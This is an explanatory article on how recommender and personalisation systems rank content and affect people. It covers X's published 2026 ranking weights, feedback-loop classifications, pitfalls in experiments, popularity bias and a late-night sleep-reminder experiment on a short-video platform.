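# How recommender and personalisation systems affect people and society

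## How a system decides what each person sees

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a person by predicting how that person will respond. Such systems choose items for social media feeds, music and film services, news apps and online shops, as well as many of the advertisements shown there. Personalisation is the wider practice of varying content, advertisements, prices or answers based on data about the individual.

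*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes recommendation from search, content moderation and social media. Search needs an explicit query, and its results usually vary much less from person to person. Content moderation removes material that breaks a platform's rules, and a recommender chooses from what remains. Social media affects people through its buttons, its layout and the behaviour of its users, as well as through recommendations.

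The field of recommender systems took shape in the early 1990s. Castells and Jannach (2023), in *Recommender Systems*, trace it to Tapestry, a 1992 email filter from Xerox's PARC laboratory, and to GroupLens, a 1994 system that recommended news items rated highly by readers with similar tastes. In their example, one user has given three items 3, 4 and 3 stars. A second user gave two of those items the same ratings, and gave 5 stars to an item the first user has never rated. A method based on users with similar tastes would predict that the first user will like that item too. More generally, the system uses a function f(u, i) to estimate the value of item i for user u, and recommends the items with the highest estimates. Castells and Jannach point out that this value can include the provider's profit as well as value to the user.

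Systems have since come to rely less on star ratings and more on engagement, meaning behaviour recorded in ordinary use, such as clicks, watch time, likes, replies and shares. Engagement data are plentiful but noisy. A purchase does not prove that the buyer liked the product, and a person who did not buy it may dislike it or may never have come across it.

### Who has a stake in the ranking

Stakeholders are everyone whom recommendations affect. Users want to find things worth their time without searching, and some want a say in how the selection works. Creators, who include publishers, musicians and sellers as well as people who post, want an audience and often an income. Advertisers want to reach likely buyers. A platform's goals depend on its business. A subscription service needs people to keep subscribing, a shop needs sales, and a network funded by advertising needs attention to sell.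 Stray and colleagues rightly include people who never use the service, because product recommendations can shift buying habits enough to affect the environment.

These interests often conflict, and a single user's interests can conflict with one another. Stray and colleagues give the example of a system that can infer an eating disorder from someone's behaviour. If research indicates that dieting videos harm such people, should the system withhold videos the person has said they want to see?

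### From candidates to a score

Large platforms rank items in stages because running an elaborate prediction on every available item at every visit would take too much computation. The For You feed of X, formerly Twitter, is a good example because X published its production code and settings in August 2026. Antipov (2026) described the main settings in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, an article for the Russian news site SecurityLab. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned walkthrough by someone who read the repository with the help of AI, follows one request through the code.

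When someone opens the feed, X's system first collects a few thousand candidate posts out of millions. One component, Thunder, supplies recent posts from accounts the person follows. Another, Phoenix, searches beyond those accounts. It represents the viewer and each post as lists of numbers learned from past behaviour, and retrieves the posts whose numbers best fit the viewer's. Filters then remove duplicates, posts the person has already seen, and posts from accounts the person has blocked. Antipov also reports that posts older than 48 hours are removed, though according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5* the age limits vary by candidate source. Posts outside this pool cannot appear in the feed, even if they would have scored highly.

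Phoenix then makes about sixty estimates of how the viewer would respond to each candidate. These include the probability of a like, reply, repost, copied link, block or report, and the number of seconds the viewer would spend looking at the candidate. A candidate's estimates do not depend on the other candidates in the pool.

A formula then turns the estimates into one number:

score = sum over actions of (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)

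The model learns the probabilities from data, but the company chooses the weights, which can matter as much as the predictions. An invented example has two posts, a recipe and an insult, and only two actions.

| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | Score if like = 1, reply = 10 | Score if like = 1, reply = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Insult | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.09 |

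With a weight of 10 on replies, the recipe scores 1 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.20 and the insult scores 1 × 0.04 + 10 × 0.05 = 0.54, so the insult comes first. With equal weights, the recipe comes first, even though the posts, the viewer and the predictions are the same. Ordering items by their predicted engagement is called engagement-based ranking, and critics dispute whether that engagement is a good guide to what people value.

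The weights of 1 and 10 are invented, but X's published weights, 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply, have the same ratio. With X's weights, the recipe would score 0.10 on those two actions and the insult 0.27. A repost has a weight of 1, a follow 4 and a copied link 20. Each predicted second of viewing adds 0.004, so on the raw coefficients 25 seconds of reading would add 0.10, as much as the recipe gets from likes and replies together.

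Unwelcome responses have large negative weights: −31.2 for blocking the author, −43.2 for "not interested", −58.8 for muting and −234 for a report. The report weight multiplies the probability that this particular viewer will report the post, not the number of reports already made. After the release, many people mistakenly divided 234 by 0.5, the weight for a like, and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Antipov notes that X's developers added an explanation to the code on 14 August to correct this. Reports are on average more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so the weight has to be large to have any influence. In the invented example, if the insult's report probability is a thousandth of its like probability, or 0.00004, the penalty is about 0.009 and the insult stays well ahead of the recipe. To bring the insult down to the recipe's level, the model would have to predict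 a report from roughly one such viewer in 1,400.

### From the score to the screen, and back

After scoring posts, X's code makes further adjustments before it sets the order of the feed. It first compresses all negative scores into a narrow range just above zero, which keeps those posts at the bottom. It then allows some exploration, which means showing items whose appeal is uncertain in order to learn about them. The code can move one post up to about fifteenth or sixteenth place if the post has fewer than 1,000 views and its author has fewer than 1,000 followers.

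The system reduces the scores of repeated posts by the same author. It multiplies each post's score by 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5^k, where k is the number of that author's posts already ranked higher, so the first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75%, and none falls below 25%. Posts from accounts the viewer does not follow keep 75% of their score. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that replies and reposts from accounts the viewer follows also keep 75%, so only original posts from those accounts avoid this reduction. A last step penalises posts that resemble one another, giving up some score for variety. Castells and Jannach describe the same general pattern elsewhere, in which a core algorithm produces a ranking that further algorithms and business rules then modify.

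X's system selects 50 of the ranked posts and shows 35, which leaves room for a later safety check to remove some. The check is stricter for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. For example, a spam filter that flags doubtful posts can hide a post from people who don't follow its author while followers still see it. This may explain some complaints of "shadowbanning", the unannounced hiding of someone's posts. The system adds advertisements last and may move ordinary posts so that the advertisements appear next to suitable material. A separate system with a different objective often chooses the advertisements.

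The system then logs how the viewer responds. Recent actions become part of the viewer's history and change what the system retrieves on later visits. The model itself changes more slowly, when the company retrains it on accumulated records. Those records cover only responses to posts that people saw, so the system's past choices determine much of what it can learn. This cycle is a feedback loop, in which a system's output changes the people, data or content it later learns from.

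Antipov reports that X uses a negative reaction for ranking only if the person saw the post in the home feed, so a group that shares a link in a chat and reports the post together should achieve little. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* is more cautious, noting that although the scoring formula does not use the number of reports, a coordinated campaign could still have an effect through training data or moderation.

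### What X has published

Twitter first released ranking code on 31 March 2023. Fortune (2023) described a system that broadly works by gathering posts, scoring them with machine learning and filtering them. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University found that predicted negative feedback had a high weight, which it considered partly beneficial because users could improve their feeds by marking what they did not want. The institute also warned that platforms change their weights frequently, and Twitter had already updated the published file once. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics highlighted the advantage for paying subscribers, whose posts' scores could double for people who did not follow them and quadruple for people who did.

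X has since replaced that system. According to the newsletter helloai, the old design used hundreds of hand-made features, while the new one relies almost entirely on one large model. The model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern chatbots, and the documentation in xAI's *x-algorithm* (2026) traces it to Grok-1, an earlier language model from Elon Musk's AI company. X first released the new code in January 2026, when, as PPC Land (2026) reported, Musk promised a new release every four weeks. An update in May added a version that outsiders could run. The release of 13 August was the first in the new series with the working weights. It also included the visibility filters and the code that trains the model. At the same time, X began testing a page where, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, regular posters can download a file showing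 whether X has applied labels to their account or posts.

The August code also shows the effect of a single adjustment. In July, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced a boost for "mutuals", people who follow each other. Ammon News' *X just tweaked its algorithm to make it more friendly, less battleground* (2026) quotes Bier's reason, which was that without information about mutuals, reply sections had come to feel like "a battleground with people you don't recognize". In the published settings, an original post from a mutual can have a reply weight of 20, compared with 5 for other posts. If the predicted probability of a reply is 0.02, the reply term adds 0.40 to the post's score instead of 0.10. Because the weight is multiplied by that probability, a mutual's post that the viewer is unlikely to answer gains almost nothing.

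Outsiders still cannot reproduce anyone's feed because the release leaves out the live model's trained parameters and the advertising auction. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* questioned whether publishing part of the code could bring clarity while the role of Grok remained uncertain. It is also unclear whether the published code is the code that runs. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reported that Musk promised in July to open the entire codebase after a security review and to invite third parties to check that the two match. The settings also date quickly, so the August weights are best read as a snapshot of one platform at that time. By October Musk was describing new models to predict viewing time and whether people read a post to the end, but IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) found no explanation of when they would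 arrive or how much they would count.

### Amplification depends on the baseline

Much of the public argument about these systems concerns amplification, the extra visibility that an item gets from ranking. Researchers need a baseline to measure it, and they often use a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, with no prediction.

Suppose a post reaches 300 people in a ranked feed, but would have reached 100 in a chronological feed and 600 in a feed that put the most-liked posts first. The ranking tripled the post's audience compared with the chronological feed and halved it compared with the most-liked feed. A claim that the platform "amplified" the post is therefore incomplete unless it names the feed used for comparison.

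A chronological feed is not neutral either, because it favours accounts that post often or when their followers are online. Users may also have found many of the accounts they follow through earlier recommendations. The comparison is impossible for a post that reached someone who does not follow its author, because the chronological feed would not have shown that person the post, so there is no ratio to calculate. People would also post and share differently if the whole platform changed its feed. Stray and colleagues stress how hard it is to separate a recommender's effect from what users create, consume and share of their own accord.

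### How to read the experiments

A randomised experiment deals with part of this difficulty by assigning people to different feeds by chance. The groups then differ at the start only by luck, so a later gap larger than luck would produce is evidence that the feed caused it. Researchers often report the gap in standard deviations (SD), where one SD is the typical spread of a measure across people. If scores on a 100-point scale have an SD of 20 points, an effect of 0.1 SD is 2 points, which would move a person from the middle of a bell-shaped distribution past about 4% of the others. An effect of 0.5 SD is 10 points and would move the same person past about 19%.

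## Classifications of the loops, the effects and the studies

An effect of 0.1 SD on polarisation is hard to interpret unless we know how the researchers defined polarisation. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) reports at least twelve definitions in the literature. Computer scientists, sociologists, marketing researchers and others study recommenders, often using different words for the same thing. Four classifications help to sort their findings, by the route through which a recommendation has an effect, the effect itself, the parties involved and the kind of harm. We can compare them using an imaginary music service that automatically fills each listener's queue and favours hits, although a minority of its listeners prefer jazz.

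### Five feedback loops

Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, sort feedback loops by the part of the system that a decision changes. They checked the scheme against 24 papers on automated decisions and could classify every example.

| Loop | What the recommendation changes | In the music service |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who uses the system | Jazz fans hear little they like and cancel |
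| Individual | The person's actual tastes or opinions | A listener who hears pop every day comes to like it more |
| Feature | The system's record of the person | A listener's history fills with pop because pop was in the queue |
| Model | The data used to retrain the model | The service gets no responses to the jazz tracks it never played |
| Outcome | The response itself | A listener finishes a song only because it came on next, and the service counts a success |

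One play can feed several of these loops at once, but the distinction between the individual loop and the feature loop matters for claims that recommenders change what people want. If a jazz fan's history contains more pop every month, the fan's taste may have changed, or the service may simply have played more pop.

Pagan and colleagues simulated each loop separately on a platform with 1,000 users and one item. Each user's interest in the item is a number between 0 and 1. The system's only input is how often the user has clicked on relevant recommendations. It predicts the probability of a click from this, shows the item if the prediction exceeds 0.5, records what happens and retrains. The users belong to two groups, whose average interest is 0.7 and 0.3 in the sampling, individual and outcome simulations.

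In the sampling simulation, users leave if they don't get the recommendation, and each replacement is more likely to come from whichever group is larger. The group less interested in the item shrank from 504 users to 89 over 10,000 steps and stayed at about that size. The remaining users were also unusually interested in the item, so they no longer represented either group well.

For the individual loop, each user's interest moves towards what the system decides:

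new interest = (1 − a) × old interest + a × d

Here d is 1 if the system shows the item and 0 if it does not, and a sets the speed of change. As an illustration, if a is 0.1, a user who starts at 0.6 and is always shown the item moves to 0.64 and then 0.676. A user who starts at 0.4 and is never shown it moves to 0.36 and then 0.324, so the gap between them grows from 0.2 to about 0.35 in two rounds. The simulated users split into two groups because the model assumes that people lose interest in whatever the system does not show them, so the simulation is no evidence that real users behave this way.

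The feature loop was benign. Both groups were equally interested, but the initial records understated one group's interest by 0.2. New responses gradually corrected the records, and the error had almost vanished after 50,000 steps. In the model loop, the system started with no useful knowledge and learned only from users it showed the item to. Its predictions soon became accurate for the more interested group but stayed poor much longer for the other. They eventually improved through a kind of accidental exploration, because noise in the records led the system to show the item to a few members of the less interested group.

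The outcome simulation is the most directly relevant to engagement data. In it, showing the item raised the probability of a click by 20%, and withholding it lowered the probability by the same amount. After retraining, the system's estimates were about 0.2 above the real interest of one group and 0.2 below that of the other, because it had learned from clicks that its own recommendations had influenced.

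Pagan and colleagues also describe adversarial loops, in which people react strategically to earlier decisions to get better ones. Their examples come from outside recommendation. If a college publishes its admission rule, an applicant can respond by becoming better qualified or by training for the test, which may improve only their record. In recommendation, a parent who plays a toddler's songs in a private session to keep them out of later recommendations is also controlling what gets recorded. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) proposes that users coordinate to steer a music service towards emerging artists. This resembles an adversarial loop, although the users act partly on the artists' behalf.

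The terms "positive" and "negative" cause some confusion because in systems theory a positive loop amplifies a change and a negative loop dampens it, whether or not the result is desirable. Pagan and colleagues prefer to ask whether a system reaches a stable state, and whether that state is desirable.

Their recommender example has one fixed item, so it leaves out musicians. In *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024) model creators as well as viewers. In their framework, recommendations can change what creators make and whether they take part, which changes what the system can recommend next.

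### Effects on a person, an item and a whole platform

Researchers who have identified the loop still have to decide what to measure. In the first version of their survey, dated July 2024, Pappalardo and colleagues reviewed 144 articles on social media (53 articles), online retail, urban mapping (which includes navigation, ride-hailing and accommodation) and generative AI. The survey sorts effects by the level at which researchers measure them. The table shows this classification in slightly simpler words.

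| Level | Outcome | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Diversity | Variety in what a person does, consumes or follows |
| Individual | Filter bubble | Items conform to the person's existing preferences or beliefs |
| Individual | Radicalisation | Items or a person's attributes move towards an extreme |
| Individual | Volume | A quantity for one user, such as spending |
| Item | Diversity | Variety of people who consume the item |
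| Item | Volume | A quantity for one item, such as sales |
| Model | Collapse | An AI model degrades over time |
| Systemic | Concentration | People or things gather closely together |
| Systemic | Diversity | Variety across all users or items |
| Systemic | Echo chamber | An environment reinforces opinions or choices within a group |
| Systemic | Inequality | Resources or opportunities are uneven within a group |
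| Systemic | Polarisation | Users or items separate sharply into groups |
| Systemic | Volume | A total across users or items |

Identifying a filter bubble takes different evidence from identifying an echo chamber, though people who write about social media often use the terms interchangeably. To find a filter bubble, a researcher can follow one person's recommendations and see whether they narrow towards what that person already likes. A jazz fan who hears only jazz could be in a filter bubble even if they never discuss music with anyone. An echo chamber is a property of a group, so the researcher needs to know who meets whom and whether they reinforce one another's views. A jazz forum could be an echo chamber even if it has no recommender.

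Concentration and loss of diversity can occur together, but diversity can also fall without concentration rising. Suppose a service has ten songs, each from a different genre and each with 100 plays. If one song rises to 550 plays and the other nine fall to 50 each, listening becomes more concentrated and less diverse. If the service instead replaces eight of the songs so that all ten come from two genres, and each song still gets 100 plays, genre diversity falls but no song has a larger share than before.

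The result can even reverse depending on whether a study measures individuals or the whole group. If three listeners each play three songs and have none in common, the group plays nine songs. If recommendations then lead all three to play only the same four hits, each person's variety rises from three songs to four, while the group's falls from nine to four. Pappalardo and colleagues' survey includes an experiment at a North American film retailer in which Lee and Hosanagar found this combination of effects. A company's claim that its recommendations broadened people's choices can therefore be true at the same time as a critic's claim that they narrowed the market.

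The survey's short list of outcomes makes studies easier to compare but loses some precision. It classes fragmentation into many groups as polarisation, and it uses "concentration" for both sales of hits and agreement on an opinion. It omits wellbeing and satisfaction, and it lists effects without their causes. In the music service, plays might concentrate on hits because the model lacks data on jazz, because jazz fans have left, or because friends recommend hits to one another.

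### Whose interests, and what kind of harm

*Beyond Personalization* (Abdollahpouri, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2019) classifies recommenders by whose interests enter the ranking. The three stakeholders are consumers (the users), providers (the creators) and the system (the platform). If only the consumer's interests counted, then whenever a listener u preferred song i to song j, the score f(u, i) would be at least as high as f(u, j). A service breaks this condition if it moves song j ahead because j is more profitable or because its singer has had little exposure. The score is then a compromise between several parties' interests and no longer a prediction of what the listener wants.

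Abdollahpouri and colleagues also look at how each party takes part. Listeners are passive when they let the queue run and active when they search. Providers become active when they ask for a particular audience, as with promoted posts. The system may rank providers neutrally or learn their preferences, for example from the guests an Airbnb host accepts. The platform may have no stake in which item it recommends, take a commission on sales, or pursue its own goal, such as an educational site's curriculum. The imagined music service has passive listeners and treats musicians neutrally. If record labels could pay for places in the queue, the providers would become active, but the listeners might not notice.

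Three parties are too few for some purposes. *Recommender Ecosystems*, by Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, lists vendors and advertisers separately, and the three-way scheme leaves out people outside the platform. The scheme also does not specify how much weight each party deserves.

Ethical classifications come closer to that problem. In *Recommender Systems and their Ethical Challenges*, Milano, Taddeo and Floridi identify six areas of concern: inappropriate content, privacy, autonomy and personal identity, opacity, fairness, and wider social effects. They classify each problem by whether it makes someone worse off or violates a right, and by whether the harm is immediate or the system exposes someone to a future risk. A queue full of songs that a jazz fan dislikes makes the fan worse off immediately. If a music service infers from someone's playlists that they are depressed, and stores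 the inference, it puts their privacy at risk even if their recommendations improve.

Milano and colleagues object that user-centred approaches neglect other stakeholders. Yet a method that includes everyone may still treat every interest as something to trade against the others. In *Ethical Aspects of Multi-stakeholder Recommendation Systems*, the same authors find that designers of these systems follow neoclassical welfare economics, which judges outcomes by how far they satisfy people's preferences. Milano and colleagues defend the multi-stakeholder approach against objections to this basis. A right to privacy is still hard to include in such a calculation, because a large enough gain for other people could outweigh it. The ethical scheme also identifies what might be wrong with the music service but does not estimate how many listeners or musicians the problem affects.

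### Four kinds of study

Pappalardo and colleagues classify the studies behind such estimates in two ways, which gives four combinations. A study is either empirical, using data from real users, or a simulation, using data from a model. It is also either controlled, comparing groups that receive different recommendations, or observational, assuming a single recommendation principle for everyone.

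An empirical observational study might compare a network before and after a change, as Su and colleagues did with Twitter's "Who to Follow" feature. Such studies can cover millions of people, but other things may have changed at the same time. Empirical controlled studies deal with that problem by comparing groups over the same period. Huszár and colleagues, for example, compared personalised and chronological feeds among nearly two million Twitter users. Outsiders usually need the platform's cooperation to run a controlled study.

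The simulations by Pagan and colleagues are simulated observational studies, since every user in a given run faces the same recommender. In a simulated controlled study, only some of the simulated users face it. Arora and colleagues simulated traffic in Salt Lake City and gave Google Maps' suggestions to some of the vehicles. Researchers can repeat a simulation exactly and run it for as long as they like, but the results depend on what they assume about people. Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach (2026) see simulation as a promising way to study long-term effects that short-term evaluations miss.

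Many observational studies of social media use sock puppets, which are automated accounts that follow a script. They show what the system recommends to an account that behaves in a certain way, but real people ignore many recommendations. In a simulation by Ribeiro and colleagues, users who blindly followed recommendations saw more extreme content, while users' own choices tended to reduce their exposure to it. This may explain why sock-puppet audits of YouTube have often had more alarming results than studies of people's browsing records.

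The survey's labels are a rough guide to the strength of evidence. The "controlled" group includes quasi-experiments, in which an outside event, rather than random assignment by a researcher, divides people into groups. The "observational" group includes a laboratory experiment in which Cho and colleagues manipulated the search and watch histories of 108 students.

### When the comparison group is affected too

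Even a well-run randomised trial can miss part of a recommender's effect, because the usual analysis assumes that each person's outcome depends only on their own treatment. Statisticians call this the stable unit treatment value assumption. Interference, where one participant's treatment affects another's outcome, violates it. Pappalardo and colleagues warn that a control group in a social system can never be fully isolated, because treated users' choices influence it.

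An invented formula shows how much this can matter. Suppose the minutes a person spends each day reading hostile posts equal

10 + 4 × (1 if this person has the ranked feed, otherwise 0) + 6 × (share of all users who have it)

In a typical trial, researchers move a small group to a chronological feed while nearly everyone else on the platform keeps the ranked one. People with the ranked feed then spend about 20 minutes on hostile posts and people with the chronological feed about 16, so the trial measures an effect of 4 minutes. This is the direct effect of a person's own feed. If the entire platform switched, the figure would fall from 20 to 10. The other 6 minutes come from everyone else's ranked feeds, because other users pass on hostile posts and creators write more of them when ranking rewards them. The trial correctly measures the effect of switching one person, but that is less than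 half the effect of switching everyone.

Interference can also make an effect look too large. Suppose every musician on a service gets 100 plays, and the service promotes a random half of them. If each promoted musician takes 20 plays from one of the others, the promoted musicians get 120 plays each and the others get 80, so promotion appears to add 40 plays. Promoting all the musicians would gain them no plays if listeners' total time stayed the same.

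The severity of the problem therefore depends on what people compete for or share. Abdollahpouri and colleagues observe that recommending a hit song to one listener does not make it less available to another, whereas recommending a job to one applicant can reduce another's chances of getting it. Pappalardo and colleagues likewise consider interactions between groups in online retail to be often weak and manageable. But drivers share roads, and when Cornacchia and colleagues simulated navigation apps in Milan, total carbon emissions fell if about half the drivers followed the apps but rose above the level without apps if very few or nearly all did. A trial with a handful of drivers could not have predicted this pattern.

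The treated and control groups in an experiment can be linked in two ways that are easy to overlook. If a music service trains one model on everyone's plays, the treated group's responses can alter what the control group hears. Both groups also choose from a catalogue that musicians made with the main ranking in mind. Simulation does not automatically solve this because, as Dean and colleagues point out, most simulators treat the available content as fixed. Researchers can instead randomise whole communities or countries, which keeps more of the interaction inside each group. But that leaves fewer units to compare, and a musician with listeners in many countries will still respond to all of them.

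## Retraining on past choices and the variety of what people consume

A recommender retrained on its own records learns only from the items it has recommended. A hypothetical music service shows how much this can matter.

Suppose two songs are equally good, and one listener in ten clicks on each when it is shown. By chance, the first song starts with 11 clicks and the second with 10. The service shows one song at a time, always the one with more clicks. After 1,000 showings, the first song has about 111 clicks and the second still has 10. The first song now looks about eleven times as popular, although listeners had no chance to click on the second during those showings. The service could not detect the problem from the new data, because listeners keep clicking on the first song at the usual rate.

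These records suffer from exposure bias, since they reflect what the service showed listeners as well as what they like. They also lead to popularity bias, which Abdollahpouri describes in *Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (2020) as recommending popular items even more often than their popularity warrants. This probably harms listeners with niche tastes and the musicians who serve them. A service can also seem to have solved the problem when it has not. In one of Abdollahpouri's examples, three users each get two recommendations from a catalogue of four popular and six niche items. Three of the six recommendations are for niche items, which looks balanced, but all three are for the same item, and the other five niche items are never recommended.

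An item may be popular because it is good. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, point out that a feedback loop can help by bringing a high-quality item to more people. But it is hard to tell whether an item is popular because of its quality or because the system recommended it.

### Clicks per showing, and exploration

Counting clicks per showing removes most of the first song's false lead. Suppose the service had shown each song 100 times at the start, so their click rates were 11% and 10%. After another 1,000 showings, the first song would have about 111 clicks from 1,100 showings, or 10.1%, and the songs would look almost equal, as they should. Eventually, the first song's rate would dip below 10% by chance and the service would switch to the second.

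This method fails if the second song has an unlucky start. Suppose it gets only 5 clicks from its first 100 showings, an apparent rate of 5%. The first song's rate settles near 10%, so the service never shows the second song again and never collects the data that would correct the 5% estimate.

Exploration can correct the estimate. If the service gives one in every 20 showings to the trailing song, that song gets 50 of the next 1,000 showings and about 5 more clicks, which raises its apparent click rate from 5% to 6.7%. After 20,000 showings, the rate is about 9.5%.

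But exploration achieves little if the service still ranks songs by total clicks. In the original example, the counts after 1,000 showings would be about 106 and 15 instead of 111 and 10. Even if listeners were twice as likely to click on the second song, the counts would be about 106 and 20, and the better song would keep falling further behind. If the service ranked by clicks per showing instead, and clicks exactly matched the expected rates, the better song would take the lead after about 110 showings.

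Some untested songs are bad, so exploration loses some clicks. If only 2% of listeners would click on the second song, its 50 showings would get about 1 click, while the first song would have got 5.

### Early models of the loop

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated this kind of retraining with 100 users whose tastes never changed. At every step, ten new items arrived and each user chose one item, based on a good but imperfect idea of what they would like and on how high the items were ranked. Some systems trained once, after 50 steps of random recommendations, and others retrained at every step after the first ten.

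Chaney and colleagues measured how similar two users' choices were by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number either had chosen. Two listeners with ten songs each and five in common would score 5 ÷ 15, or 0.33. Some similarity is desirable because people with similar tastes should like similar things, so they compared each system with an ideal one that knew everyone's true tastes. Systems that trained once made users' choices slightly too similar, but the effect faded. With repeated retraining, every system except random recommendation made choices more similar than the ideal system did, and users gained nothing from the extra similarity. Users who were worse off than under the ideal system also tended to have choices that had become too similar to their nearest neighbour's.

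*T-RECS* (2021), which introduced a general tool for such simulations, rebuilt this one from its published description and ran it 400 times for each system. The results were qualitatively similar, so a programming error is unlikely to explain the original findings. But both simulations make the same assumptions about how people choose.

The loop also distorts the tests that researchers use to compare recommenders. If a system's past recommendations influenced the test data, a new system that resembles the old one will tend to score well. Chaney and colleagues give the example of MovieLens, a film website whose public datasets many researchers use. The site recommends films by comparing users' tastes, so methods that do the same probably have an advantage when tested on its data.

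In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) proved a more dramatic result about a different kind of loop, in which the user's interest itself changes. They represent a user's interest in an item as a number μ with no upper or lower limit. A loop is "weakly degenerate" if, for any distance one could name, μ at some point moves further than that from its starting value. It is "strongly degenerate" if μ eventually stays beyond any such distance.

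The proof is for a system that shows the same item for ever. Weak degeneracy follows if a technical continuity condition holds and there is some threshold above which interest always has a chance of rising and below which it always has a chance of falling. Strong degeneracy follows if, in addition, each change has a maximum size, very high interest rises on average by at least some fixed amount, and very low interest falls on average by at least that amount. For example, suppose a click raises interest by 0.01, ignoring the item lowers it by 0.01, and the probability of a click is 1 / (1 + e^−μ), where μ is the user's current interest. A user with an interest of 1 clicks 73% of the time, so their interest rises by about 0.0046 per showing on average. At −1 it falls by the same amount. The theorem does not show that real tastes behave like this, and the two-song example has runaway growth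 in click counts although nobody's taste changes.

Jiang and colleagues also simulated five ways of choosing items. Systems that had perfect information about a user's interests drove those interests to extremes faster than systems that had to learn them, and random recommendation was slowest. Exploration did not always slow this shift, because it can lead a system to the items for which a user's interest grows fastest. It may therefore speed up changes in a user's interests even as it corrects the system's mistakes about them.

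### A sleep reminder that increased late-night use

These models do not show whether a little extra exposure can redirect a real system. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, describe an experiment in which extra exposure may have done so by accident. One of China's largest short-video platforms, with over 400 million daily users, wanted to reduce unhealthy late-night viewing. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos, most under thirty seconds, gently reminding viewers that it was late and time to sleep.

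From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform raised the ranking scores of these videos for a random 10% of its users. The formula was:

score = usual score + b × (1 if the user is in the treatment group, the time is between 1 and 5 a.m. and the user has not yet received a reminder, otherwise 0)

The platform kept the size of the boost, b, secret. The boost made a reminder more likely to appear and stopped once the user had received one, so it changed at most one video per user. A typical user receives about 400 videos a day.

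Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users in the treatment group with 100,000 in the control group, all active on the first day. About 18.5% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group. The percentages below are for comparisons between the two whole groups, including users who received no reminder.

| Outcome | Campaign week | Following eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
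| Use between 1 and 5 a.m. | +14.75% | +6.9% in the first week, falling to +3.6% in the eighth |
| Total use of the app | +2.18% | About +0.8% to +1.0% for six weeks, then no clear difference |
| Time spent on videos | +2.71% | About +1% for seven weeks, then no clear difference |
| Live-stream viewing | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Late-night use rose by 0.057 standard deviations and total use by 0.020. These effects are small for an average user but large for a campaign that changed so little. If the whole effect came from people who saw a reminder only because of the boost, their late-night use rose by about 93% and their total use by 13.5%.

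The platform seems to have applied the boost correctly. Among people who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. during the campaign, treated users were no more likely than control users to receive a reminder, and they did not use the app more. The message may also have worked on some people. Treated users who had not been up late in the week before the campaign used the app about 2% less at night than similar control users, although this could easily be due to chance.

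The lasting effect is much clearer for late-night use than for total use. The difference in late-night use was statistically significant at the 1% level in all eight weeks. Total use remained higher in six weeks, but in three of those the difference was significant only at the more lenient 10% level.

### Did the system discover a neglected taste?

Luo and colleagues think that the system had underestimated some users' taste for celebrity videos. Because it showed these users few such videos, their ordinary behaviour gave it little evidence of the mistake. The campaign acted as "forced exploration". People responded well to the celebrities, the system learned from this, and it kept recommending related videos after the boost ended.

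Luo and colleagues' model explains why the system might not have corrected itself earlier. Let θ be the share of celebrity content that would suit a user best and λ the share the system shows. The quality of the match is 1 − (θ − λ)², and people watch more when the match is better. Changing the recommendation policy has a cost, so the policy stays the same when new evidence would move the system's estimate only slightly. They call this range of small changes the "inaction zone".

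Suppose a user's ideal share is 0.9 but the system's estimate is 0.5, which gives a match of 0.84, and the system changes its policy only if its estimate moves by more than 0.2. Ordinary behaviour would move the estimate to 0.6, leaving the policy unchanged. Responses to the campaign move it to 0.8 instead, so the system changes the feed and the match improves to 0.99. The improvement lasts because nothing triggers a return to the old policy.

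Novelty, the simplest rival explanation, would not explain a difference eight weeks later or why the mix of recommendations changed across many categories, though people may have stayed to watch more celebrity reminders because they were new.

Advertising is a more serious rival explanation, because the videos may have reminded people how much they enjoy celebrities. To test this, Luo and colleagues separated what the system recommended from the share of recommendations that people played. They also measured closeness to celebrity content by how often each category had appeared alongside it in the feeds of its fans before the campaign. Recommendations increased most in the closest categories. If the campaign had worked mainly as an advertisement, the share played should also have risen most for celebrity content and similar videos. Instead, it rose in almost every category, with no clear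 connection to closeness.

The videos might instead have made people like the platform more as a whole. Luo and colleagues cannot rule this out, though they note that live-stream viewing did not change. That is useful but not decisive evidence against this explanation, because people may like an app more without wanting to watch live streams.

The results for individual categories fit the celebrity explanation less well. In the eight weeks after the campaign, celebrity entertainment rose from 2.03% of recommendations to about 2.04%. Games rose from 3.92% to about 4.07%, and astrology and anime also had larger relative increases than celebrity content. If the system had detected a neglected taste for celebrities, celebrity videos should have been among the categories that grew most.

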